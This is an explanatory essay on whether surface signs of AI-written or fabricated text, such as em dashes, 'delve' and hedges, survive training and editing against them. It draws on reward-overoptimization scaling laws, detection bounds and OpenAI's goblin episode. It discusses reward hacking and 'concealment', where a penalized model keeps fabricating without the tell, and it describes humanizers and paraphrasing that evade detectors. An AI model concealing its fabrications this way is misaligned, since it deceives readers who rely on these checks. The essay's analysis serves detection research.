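# Do the surface signs of unreliable AI text survive training against them?

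## What a surface tell is, and what it means to train against one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not they have the facts. Readers who cannot check every claim may judge the text by its wording instead, such as a vague appeal to "experts" or a word that chatbots are known to use often. A surface tell is a feature of a text's wording or format that a reader or program uses as evidence about the text without checking its content. Many people, including developers and authors, try to remove tells by training models against them or editing them out. The question is whether a tell still marks the texts it used to mark once training or editing penalizes it.

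The em dash is a convenient example because anyone can count it. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics in early 2026, collecting about 10,000 words from nearly every model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, used 1.43, well below the mean of 3.23 in eight published essays by human writers. (Those essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so the dash was never strong evidence about a single text.) Freeburg infers that OpenAI had noticed the habit and tuned it away. This is plausible, since in November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed users who told it to leave em dashes out (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*). But a count of dashes cannot establish what OpenAI did in training, or whether GPT-5.4 makes fewer things up than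 GPT-4.1.

### False, or machine-written?

A fabrication is a specific claim, quotation or reference that a model states as fact but that is false or has no source. The common word is hallucination, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes as plausible but nonfactual content, often with no indication that the model made it up. Because that indication is often missing, readers look for a tell of fabrication, which is a surface tell that they take as evidence of made-up content. A tell of machine authorship, by contrast, is evidence that a model wrote the text, whether or not the text is true.

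Hedges, words or phrases such as "probably" or "I think" that express uncertainty, are the most natural candidate for a tell of fabrication. If a model's wording were well calibrated, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right, its guesses would sound uncertain. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent missing, and coded the hedges that the models produced unprompted.

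Their results illustrate the measures used to judge a detector, which is any procedure that scores a text for fabrication or machine authorship. Here, the detector flags an answer as wrong if it contains a hedge. Its recall, the share of bad items it flags, was only 24.7%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, was 64.0%. Its false positive rate, the share of good items it wrongly flags, was 11.1%. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad item above a random good one, was 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

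Some other supposed tells of fabrication are opposites, so a reader who distrusts both will trust little. Vague sourcing, such as "industry reports" or "experts argue", suggests that no source exists. Exact detail without a reference, such as a percentage to one decimal place, suggests that the model invented the figure to fill a gap.

The best-known collection of tells for machine authorship is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide that volunteer editors keep for spotting undisclosed chatbot text. It sorts overused words by period. It lists "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal" under 2023 and early 2024, and "quietly", "steady" and "dependable", along with shorter sentences, under mid-2026 onward. The guide also includes vague sourcing and hedging disclaimers about what sources are available. As of October 2026, the editors count these disclaimers among the most common signs in new machine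 text. The same phrase can therefore be a tell of either kind, depending on what the reader wants to know.

Neither kind implies the other. A journalist can invent a quotation without any software, and a chatbot can leave the word "delve" in an accurate abstract it has polished. Readers still confuse the two. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists factual errors among the cues evaluators use to decide that a machine wrote a text, and concrete detail among the cues that mislead them.

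Tells of machine authorship also spread to human prose. Words common in chatbot output, such as "meticulous", now turn up more often in everyday conversation, according to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language web pages and found that typical AI vocabulary rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26 at the start of 2026. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a 3.3-fold rise in em dashes in the discussion sections of medical preprints. Such figures are good evidence about a population of texts, but they cannot be used to tell whether a model wrote a particular page or its human author has picked up the habit.

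A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to text during generation and that anyone with the key can detect. Surface tells, unlike watermarks, arise by accident and are not designed to last.

### How training penalizes a tell

In reward-based training, a model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scorer can be a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, a judge model (a language model used to score another model's text), or a program that runs a fixed check. Wang, Tian and colleagues stress in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that each of these is a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what the developer wants.

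OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how little it takes to change how often a model uses a word. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit also spread to outputs that had never been given the reward. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. OpenAI had not meant to teach the word, and neither its rise nor its removal had anything to do with whether the answers were true.

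Developers usually add a KL penalty, a training term that holds a model close to its starting behaviour. The quantity that training maximizes is then

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number β sets the price of change. In the ideal case the maximum has an exact form: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reward is zero except for a one-point deduction when the tell appears, and β is 0.5. Every answer with the tell then becomes about 7.4 times less likely relative to every answer without it.

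Under the formula, answers without the tell keep their old proportions to one another, whether they are sound or fabricated, and the reweighting happens separately for each question. If the starting model often gave a sound answer without the tell, that answer becomes more likely and fabrication declines. If the model lacked the knowledge to answer and its tell-free answers were also fabricated, those fabrications become more likely. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the same penalty can have either effect.

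Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim for it. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. Early on, a high score goes with real quality, but stronger optimization pushes the model toward outputs unlike those the scorer learned from, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial correlates of quality. A tell is a measure of fabrication in this sense, because the two tend to occur together in the texts people have seen so far. Penalizing the tell rewards a model for fabricating without it as much as for telling the truth. Goodhart's law does not predict whether fabrication itself will increase or decrease.

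### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure here means any process, such as training, selection or rewriting, that favours outputs with fewer tells. Its three main sources differ in what they can change.

Readers' approval is the most diffuse of them, and it can add tells as well as remove them. Juzek and Ward, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), showed people pairs of scientific abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of the words that Meta's Llama model uses more often after learning from human feedback. Over 4,039 ratings, people chose that version 52.4% of the time. Nobody would notice a preference that small in a single rating, but training on many thousands of ratings can amplify it. In this case approval would have been adding tells of machine authorship. If raters came to dislike the same words, the same process would remove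 them.

A developer can also use a detector as the reward, so that an answer loses points whenever the detector flags it. How easily a model can learn to evade the detector depends partly on what the detector reads. A judge model may react to the wording alone or may compare the claims with sources. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, so it does not depend directly on the wording. Researchers have trained models against several kinds of detector, with widely varying results.

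Rewriting a model's output does not change the model. A humanizer is a tool that rewrites machine text so that it reads, or scores, as human. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes one, a plugin for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that uses Wikipedia's list of signs as instructions on what to avoid. Authors do the same by hand. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", another word common in ChatGPT's output, kept rising. They suggest that some authors had begun to select or edit what the model gave them. In 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), found that such marker words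 spiked around 2024 and then declined. Editing for style does not check claims, so false claims normally remain. The Wikipedia editors warn that treating the signs themselves as the problem "could just make detection harder".

### An invented example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain fabrications and 800 are sound. A tell appears in 140 of the fabricated answers and 80 of the sound ones. A reader who flags every answer with the tell flags 220, of which 140 contain fabrications, so precision is 64%. The reader catches 140 of the 200 fabricated answers, so recall is 70%. A tell with these rates would be useful, and better than most real ones.

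When a developer penalizes a tell in training, the tell may survive or disappear. If it disappears, the fabrications have either stopped (correction) or continued without the tell (concealment).

| | Fabrications | Of these, with the tell | Sound answers with the tell | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 200 | 140 | 80 of 800 | 64% | 70% |
| Concealment | 200 | 10 | 32 of 800 | 24% | 5% |
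| Correction | 60 | 0 | at most 80 of 940 | 0% | 0% |
| Survival | 100 | 70 | 90 of 900 | 44% | 70% |

Under concealment, the model still produces 200 fabrications, and a reader who relies on the tell catches 10 of them. Correction replaces the 140 fabrications that used to carry the tell with sound answers that lack it. The 60 fabrications that never had the tell remain, so any flag still raised is a false alarm.

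When the tell survives training, its precision also falls, from 64% to 44%. The tell still appears in 70% of fabrications and 10% of sound answers, as it did at the start, but fabrications have become rarer, so a larger share of the flags land on sound answers. Someone watching only precision might wrongly conclude that the tell had decayed.

Correction and concealment look much alike to someone who watches only the tell. Flags fall from 220 to 42 in one case and to 80 or fewer in the other, and recall drops to almost nothing in both. Because the tell stops working whether training succeeds or fails, its disappearance alone cannot show which has happened. The two cases differ by 140 fabrications, and finding them requires checking the claims themselves with a method that played no part in the training. Real training will usually produce a mixture of correction and concealment, which makes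 it even more necessary to count fabrications separately.

Training can't correct tells of machine authorship in this sense, because although it can make a false answer true, it can't change the fact that a machine wrote it. When GPT-5.4 uses fewer em dashes, one piece of evidence about authorship becomes weaker, whether OpenAI meant to hide anything or just disliked the dashes.

There are three positions on whether tells survive. The first is that they disappear, because training or editing can remove any feature that a scorer can measure. The second is that they persist, because penalties miss some of a model's habits and the model develops new ones as old ones disappear. The third is that survival depends on what causes the tell. On this view, a habit of style is easy to remove, but a feature that appears because the model doesn't know the answer is harder to remove without also removing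 the fabrication.

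## The case that tells disappear

The argument that tells disappear applies Goodhart's law. A tell is only a proxy for fabrication. A model can change its wording more easily than it can become accurate, and training favours the easier change. So if developers penalize a tell for long enough, it stops being useful to readers.

### The tell is a proxy

A penalty on the phrase "experts argue" is the same whether or not the experts exist. Wang and colleagues use the term "compression" for the way a scorer reduces many different answers to one number, so that a valid proof and an invented argument can score the same.

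For surface tells, this premise is true by definition, since the reader uses them without checking the content. Why the proxy correlates with its target matters more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose long answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words. Training that rewards length will then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Vague sourcing could work the same way in reverse. If a model writes a vague phrase because it lacks a source, removing the phrase does not supply one.

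### What each change costs

KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model, makes the second premise precise. If a fraction p of a model's answers to a question already have some property, the smallest KL divergence that gives every answer that property is −log p, using natural logarithms.

Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. The tell appears in 70% of its answers, so 30% are free of it, and only one answer in a thousand is both right and free of the tell. Removing the tell requires changing the model's distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at least −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Making the model right as well requires at least −log 0.001, or about 6.9.

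Suppose instead that the model can usually answer the question. Half its answers are free of the tell, and nine-tenths of those are right. Removing the tell takes a change of 0.69, and making the model always right as well takes a change of 0.80. Right answers without the tell are a subset of all answers without it, so removing the tell can never require the larger change. But here the smallest change that removes the tell leaves the model right 90% of the time. The premise therefore always holds, but it predicts widespread concealment only on questions where the model doesn't know the answer.

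Experiments on rewriting also suggest that wording is easy to change. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, passed machine-written text repeatedly through a paraphrasing model. This hid much of it from a range of detectors, usually with only a slight loss of quality. However, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly alter the meaning of human writing when they edit it, so rewording can add errors of its own. A scorer that looks only at wording does not penalize the model for these errors.

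### How training overshoots

The standard evidence for the third premise is Gao and colleagues' experiment, which used models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models.

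They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward R followed

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The first peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level about 2.7 times further out.

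With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection, keeping the best of about 6 answers gives d = 1 and a true reward of 0.75. The true reward peaks at 1 with the best of about 150 answers, then falls back to 0.75 with the best of about 22,000. With the best of 24 million it is zero, no better than taking the first answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran n up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted. They are more cautious about the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so probably fails very close to the starting model.

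Throughout the decline in true reward, the measured score keeps rising. It rises because it is the quantity being maximized, and nothing in the procedure refers to the true reward. Why the true reward falls is less obvious. Suppose first that the measured score is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in true reward is the gain in score multiplied by

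Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Noise of this kind shrinks the gain in quality but cannot make quality fall.

For the fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any that the scorer learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the scorer goes on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They link α to the noise and β to this second failure. A KL penalty did not repair it. In their runs the penalty worked much like stopping early: it limited how far the model moved but bought no extra true reward at a given distance. (They warn that this result may depend on their settings.)

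These curves show that a proxy fails under enough pressure, but the argument needs evidence that a model penalized for surface signs will go on inventing things in cleaner prose. In the rising part of each curve, optimizing the proxy improved the "true" reward, so training does not always make the easy change first. That reward was also another model's score, and the experiment did not count fabrications.

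*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Models, especially smaller ones, exploited simple features such as length. The paper also tested a correction for length, which is closer to penalizing a tell. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance, but it did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Evidently, the models could still exploit other features.

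The safe amount of optimization pressure depends on what the scorer has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons, M, used to train the scorer. The gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks a decline. Doubling the useful K would require squaring the number of comparisons, which would take the paper's largest dataset from 300,000 to 90 billion. If a similar law holds for scorers that learn to recognize fabrication, more data will postpone the failure, but the delay will grow slowly with the amount of data.

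### What a penalized tell can still do

The conclusion that the tell stops being useful needs more care than the premises. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical answers, 200 were fabricated, and the tell appeared in 70% of the fabricated answers and 10% of the sound ones. Suppose the model doesn't know the answers to 200 of the questions, so anything it could say in response to them is fabricated, and that it knows the answers to the other 800. A developer then applies the ideal penalty, which makes each answer with the tell 7.4 times less likely relative to answers without it.

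This is pure concealment, since all 200 fabrications remain. The tell now appears in 48 of them and in about 12 sound answers, so recall has dropped from 70% to 24%, while precision has risen from 64% to 80%. Doubling the penalty lowers recall to 4% and raises precision to about 83%.

So a uniform penalty makes the tell rare, but a reader who sees it still has good reason to be suspicious. Its absence becomes much less reassuring. Before the penalty, 8% of the answers without the tell were fabricated. That share rises to 16% after the penalty and to 19% under the larger penalty, almost the same as the 20% for all answers.

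Precision can also collapse, as it did in the earlier example of concealment, but only if training removes the tell more thoroughly from fabrications than from sound answers. A scorer that penalizes a vague phrase only in doubtful contexts could cause this. The disappearance argument doesn't depend on precision collapsing, because if nearly all fabrications lack the tell, a reader who relies on it will miss them.

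### A ceiling on detecting machine authorship

The argument has a mathematical version for machine authorship. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the overlap between machine text and human text limits how well any detector can perform.

They measure overlap with the total variation distance (TV). For any set of texts, there is a probability that a model's text falls in the set and a probability that a human's text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

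A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its recall is the probability that machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that human text does. Recall can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and the area under the highest curve this rule allows gives the bound:

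AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. A university that is willing to falsely flag 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of machine texts at a TV of 0.5, and at most 11% at 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem applies to any detector that bases its score on the text alone. It covers only one text at a time, and detection is easier for a reader who has many texts from the same source. The pessimistic conclusion depends on a separate assumption, that better models write text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but hard to verify, because nobody can measure TV directly for long texts. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after sorting the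 whole vocabulary into five groups, and found that it shrank as the models grew. This is weak evidence, because merging words into groups can only hide differences between texts, so the full texts may be much further apart than estimated.

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) also holds that accurate detection is impossible in many practical cases. But the distance between human and machine text need not shrink. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors, and the best made almost no errors, which implies a TV close to 1 for the texts they used. According to *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026), most studies still find a narrower vocabulary in machine text than in human text. Training could even increase the distance. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*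 (2026) speculates that rewarding models for checkable solutions, with no human reader involved, pushes them toward a compressed dialect that suits them and not people. A developer can also increase the distance on purpose with a watermark, and the bound then allows near-perfect detection.

The bound does not limit fact-checking. "Mexico and the United States signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in 1848" is true whoever wrote it. If people and models produce that sentence equally often, its text can't show whether a person or a model wrote it, but a reader can still look up the date. Changing 1848 to 1849 would make the sentence false without changing its style. Fact-checkers use evidence from outside the text, which the theorem's detectors do not have.

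The theorem also limits how well stylistic tells can reveal fabrication, because it holds for any two sources of text. If training makes fabricated and sound answers alike in style, no detector that uses style alone can distinguish them.

### Human language is moving too

Human and machine text can also become more alike because people start to write like chatbots. Skai.gr's *Γιατί τα εργαλεία ανίχνευσης κειμένου από AI είναι καταδικασμένα* (August 2026), a Greek version of a Washington Post article, reports the argument that if people pick up chatbots' sentence structure as well as their vocabulary, the two kinds of language may become very hard to tell apart, and detectors will become less reliable however good they are today.

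The best evidence for this comes from speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They estimated how often speakers would have used each word ChatGPT favours if ChatGPT had not been released, based on other words that had followed the same trend until then. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. A second analysis, of 22 million words of podcast speech, supports the same conclusion, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

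Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

But use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Yakura and colleagues note that the reversal coincided with a new free ChatGPT model and with growing public awareness of "delve" as a sign of AI. People may be dropping only the borrowed words they know as signs of AI. If so, the best-known tells would be the least reliable guide to how far human and AI language have converged.

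Written evidence is harder to interpret because, as *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out, readers can't tell from text alone whether a writer has absorbed a model's habits or used the model. TechRadar's *AI vocabulary is creeping into research written under human names* reports computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı's analysis of 18,989 abstracts, which found that words associated with AI became about seven times as common in computational linguistics after late 2022 but barely changed in frequency in mathematics. Mıhcı argues that a second AI model can rewrite a machine draft until its tells fade, and that the result appears under a real person's name once a human editor approves it. Detector developers who collect recent papers as samples of human writing will then collect machine style too. Mıhcı founded a humanizer company and so has an interest in claiming that detection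 is failing, but the problem with the samples is real regardless.

*Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation so that nobody mistakes their work for a chatbot's. Models are changing too. *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了* (程, 2026), a humorous Chinese commentary, says that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes at one-eighth of the human rate. GPT-4.1 used them about three times as often as the human essayists in Freeburg's sample. If both figures are right, the tell has reversed, and a long essay without any em dashes is now weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

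## The case that tells persist

A reader who knows that GPT-6 Astra avoids em dashes can treat their absence as a clue. Machine text stays recognizable as long as it differs from human text in some way, no matter which habits it has lost. People who expect tells to persist can argue that small differences are enough to identify machine text, that training keeps producing new ones, and that even the most famous tells take years to fade.

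### Small differences add up

Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detection applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that readers often have many. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Suppose that n posts are independent of one another and all come from the same source, either a human or a machine. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, measured on whole sets of n posts, is then

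TV for n samples = 1 − exp(−nC + smaller terms)

C = −log min Σ m(s)^α h(s)^(1−α)

Here m(s) and h(s) are the probabilities that the machine and the human produce text s, the sum runs over all texts, and the minimum is over α between 0 and 1. The Chernoff information, C, is positive whenever the two sources differ at all. TV therefore approaches 1 as n grows, and so does the upper bound on AUROC.

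How many samples this takes depends on δ, the TV for a single sample. Chakraborty and colleagues give the number needed for an AUROC of A as on the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

so halving the difference between the sources means reading about four times as much.

Suppose a trait appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of human ones, and the sources differ in nothing else. The total variation distance between them is then 0.1. A reader who flags every sentence with the trait has a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, which is nearly useless. If the reader instead has 100 independent sentences from one source and flags the source when more than half have the trait, recall is about 82% and the false positive rate about 13%. With 400 sentences, the figures are about 98% and 2%. If the trait appeared in 52.5% and 47.5% of sentences instead, reaching the accuracy of the 400-sentence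 test would take about 1,600 sentences.

Some tells expose machine text in far fewer sentences than the formula suggests. If a phrase appeared in one machine sentence in a hundred and never in human writing, 300 independent sentences would expose 95% of machine sources with no false alarms. TV would be only 0.01, for which the formula gives tens of thousands of sentences.

In experiments on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, Chakraborty and colleagues also found that more text helps detection. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. A simple classifier scored 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. If the scores were roughly normal, a second independent text should have raised 0.73 to only about 0.81, so the extra text probably doesn't explain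 the whole increase.

Sentences in one document are not independent, however, since they share a topic, a genre and usually an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to documents made up of groups of related sentences. This adds to the number of sentences needed a term

(1/δ) × Σ (c − 1)ρ

and a further term that combines it with the original formula. For each group, c is the number of sentences and ρ is how strongly they depend on one another. If the groups are small and the dependence is weak, the extra cost is modest. But if an author's habits run through the whole document, the document is a single group, and the number of sentences needed grows along with the number available.

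In the example, suppose that some authors use the trait more than others, so that its presence in any two sentences of a document has a correlation of 0.05. A document of any length then carries less information about the trait than 20 independent sentences would, and AUROC never gets above about 0.74. Real authors do vary widely. In Freeburg's sample of human essays, the highest rate of em dashes was about fifty times the lowest. A reader can partly get around this by counting many different traits, because an author who likes dashes may not like lists of three.

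Schnell (2026) generalizes the objection in *Who Wrote This?*. More text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but it drives the error to zero only under further assumptions about how the sources differ. There is also no single human source or single machine source. A mathematician and a schoolchild write differently, the same model writes differently under different prompts, and both people and models change over time. A detector that separates one human source from one model may therefore fail on another pair.

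The argument is much weaker for fabrication. A reader can pool an account's posts because one source usually wrote them all. But an answer may contain nineteen real references and one invented reference, and reading the real ones more closely will not show which one is invented. Small differences in style between sound and fabricated claims could show that a large batch of answers contains many fabrications, but not which claims to distrust.

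### Training adds tells as it removes them

Pooling works only if some differences remain. One reason to think developers won't eventually remove them all is that training creates habits they didn't intend. The best-documented example is the spread of references to goblins in ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI traced to the reward for its "Nerdy" personality.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Both had become more common ("gremlin" by 52%), but the increase did not seem especially alarming at the time. Their use rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

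Mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, whose instructions were to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI's figures imply that an average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response without that personality. OpenAI then found the reward responsible by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not.

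As goblins became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described how a loop could then reinforce it. Some rewarded answers contained goblins. Developers reused model answers as examples for further training, and a model trained on them became more likely to mention goblins again. In the examples used for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

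OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

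The episode shows that a habit can outlast both the reward that caused it and the feature the reward was for. It is weaker evidence that any particular tell will last, because OpenAI could filter out the words once it knew which ones to look for. The case for persistence depends on new tells appearing at least as fast as developers remove old ones.

A comparison by the marketing agency Graphite suggests that many tells remain. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known AI tells 29% less often than human writers do, but talks about what things are not at 12 times the human rate. Claude models make comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people, and Gemini models use intensifiers 13 times as often. According to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese technology article, the study compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 from nine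 models. It identified nearly 13,000 words, phrases and structures more common in the machine text, about 65% of them distinctive of a single model family.

Some of these habits may be old ones that nobody had counted, but others have grown. Druck found that Claude's score for mannered prose has risen by 19% since Opus 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses 99% fewer em dashes than its predecessor. But 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appear at least twice as often in its articles as in human ones on the same topics, according to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026). Its overall word choice moved closer to the human sample, with a measure of divergence falling from 0.064 to 0.052. GPT-6 Astra's moved further away, according to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an October update to the study, which is evidence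 that better models don't always write more like people.

These models all answered the same prompt, which did not ask them to sound human, so the figures describe their default style. The text may have far fewer tells if a user asks for a different style or edits the result.

Removing a famous tell does not necessarily make the rest of the text more natural. In a test of 900 English questions by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 went from 6.4 em dashes per reply to about one per 20 replies, and its answers became 43% shorter. Yet it had an estimated 25% chance of beating its predecessor in a comparison of naturalness, 爱范儿 reports.

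### Famous tells fade slowly and unevenly

"Delve" is a good test of what happens after people learn about a tell. Researchers publicly named it and other marker words in March and April 2024, and Geng and Trotta found that the words' use in preprint abstracts began to decline that April. Another group attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May. Geng and Trotta replied that a new model would have caused a later drop. The gap is only about a month, but it suggests that the decline began because authors avoided the words, not because of a new model. It is weaker evidence about why the decline continued.

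The decline has been uneven in full articles. For *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. The table gives the share of articles containing each word at least once.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
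| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |

"Delve" fell by more than half in 2025 but remained about four times as common as before ChatGPT. "Intricate" fell less, "crucial" levelled off, and "underscore" nearly doubled. Of the 80 terms, 30 became less common that year.

Geng and Trotta suggest that ordinary words such as "significant" survive because they don't make readers suspicious. A shortage of the words that models avoid may last even longer as a sign. An author can search a draft for "delve" and replace it, but *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that adding missing words back naturally is harder. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that most models use "the" and "of" less when they rewrite abstracts, and both words have become less common in real abstracts. The same paper found that GPT-5 and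 DeepSeek have a newer tendency to put "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and from 2025 both words appeared in real titles more often than earlier trends predicted.

The em dash became a tell later than "delve". Goedecke reports in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did not overuse em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Goedecke favors the explanation that AI companies began to scan books printed around 1900, when writers used more dashes, but admits that this is largely speculation. Human raters may simply have liked the dashes.

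Before November 2025, ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when users told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to*. Freeburg gave four models the same instruction. GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words, more than the average for the human essays, and DeepSeek V3 wrote 1.57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote none. The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 suggests that developers can fix this kind of problem within a few generations of models.

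Em dash use has fallen in the newest models, but not in human documents. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* analysed 69,632 preprints from medRxiv, a medical preprint server. Its author, Przemysław Czuma, registered the analysis plan before computing the main results. The share of discussion sections with at least one em dash was 4.4% in 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, so the rise may have stopped, but there was no clear decline.

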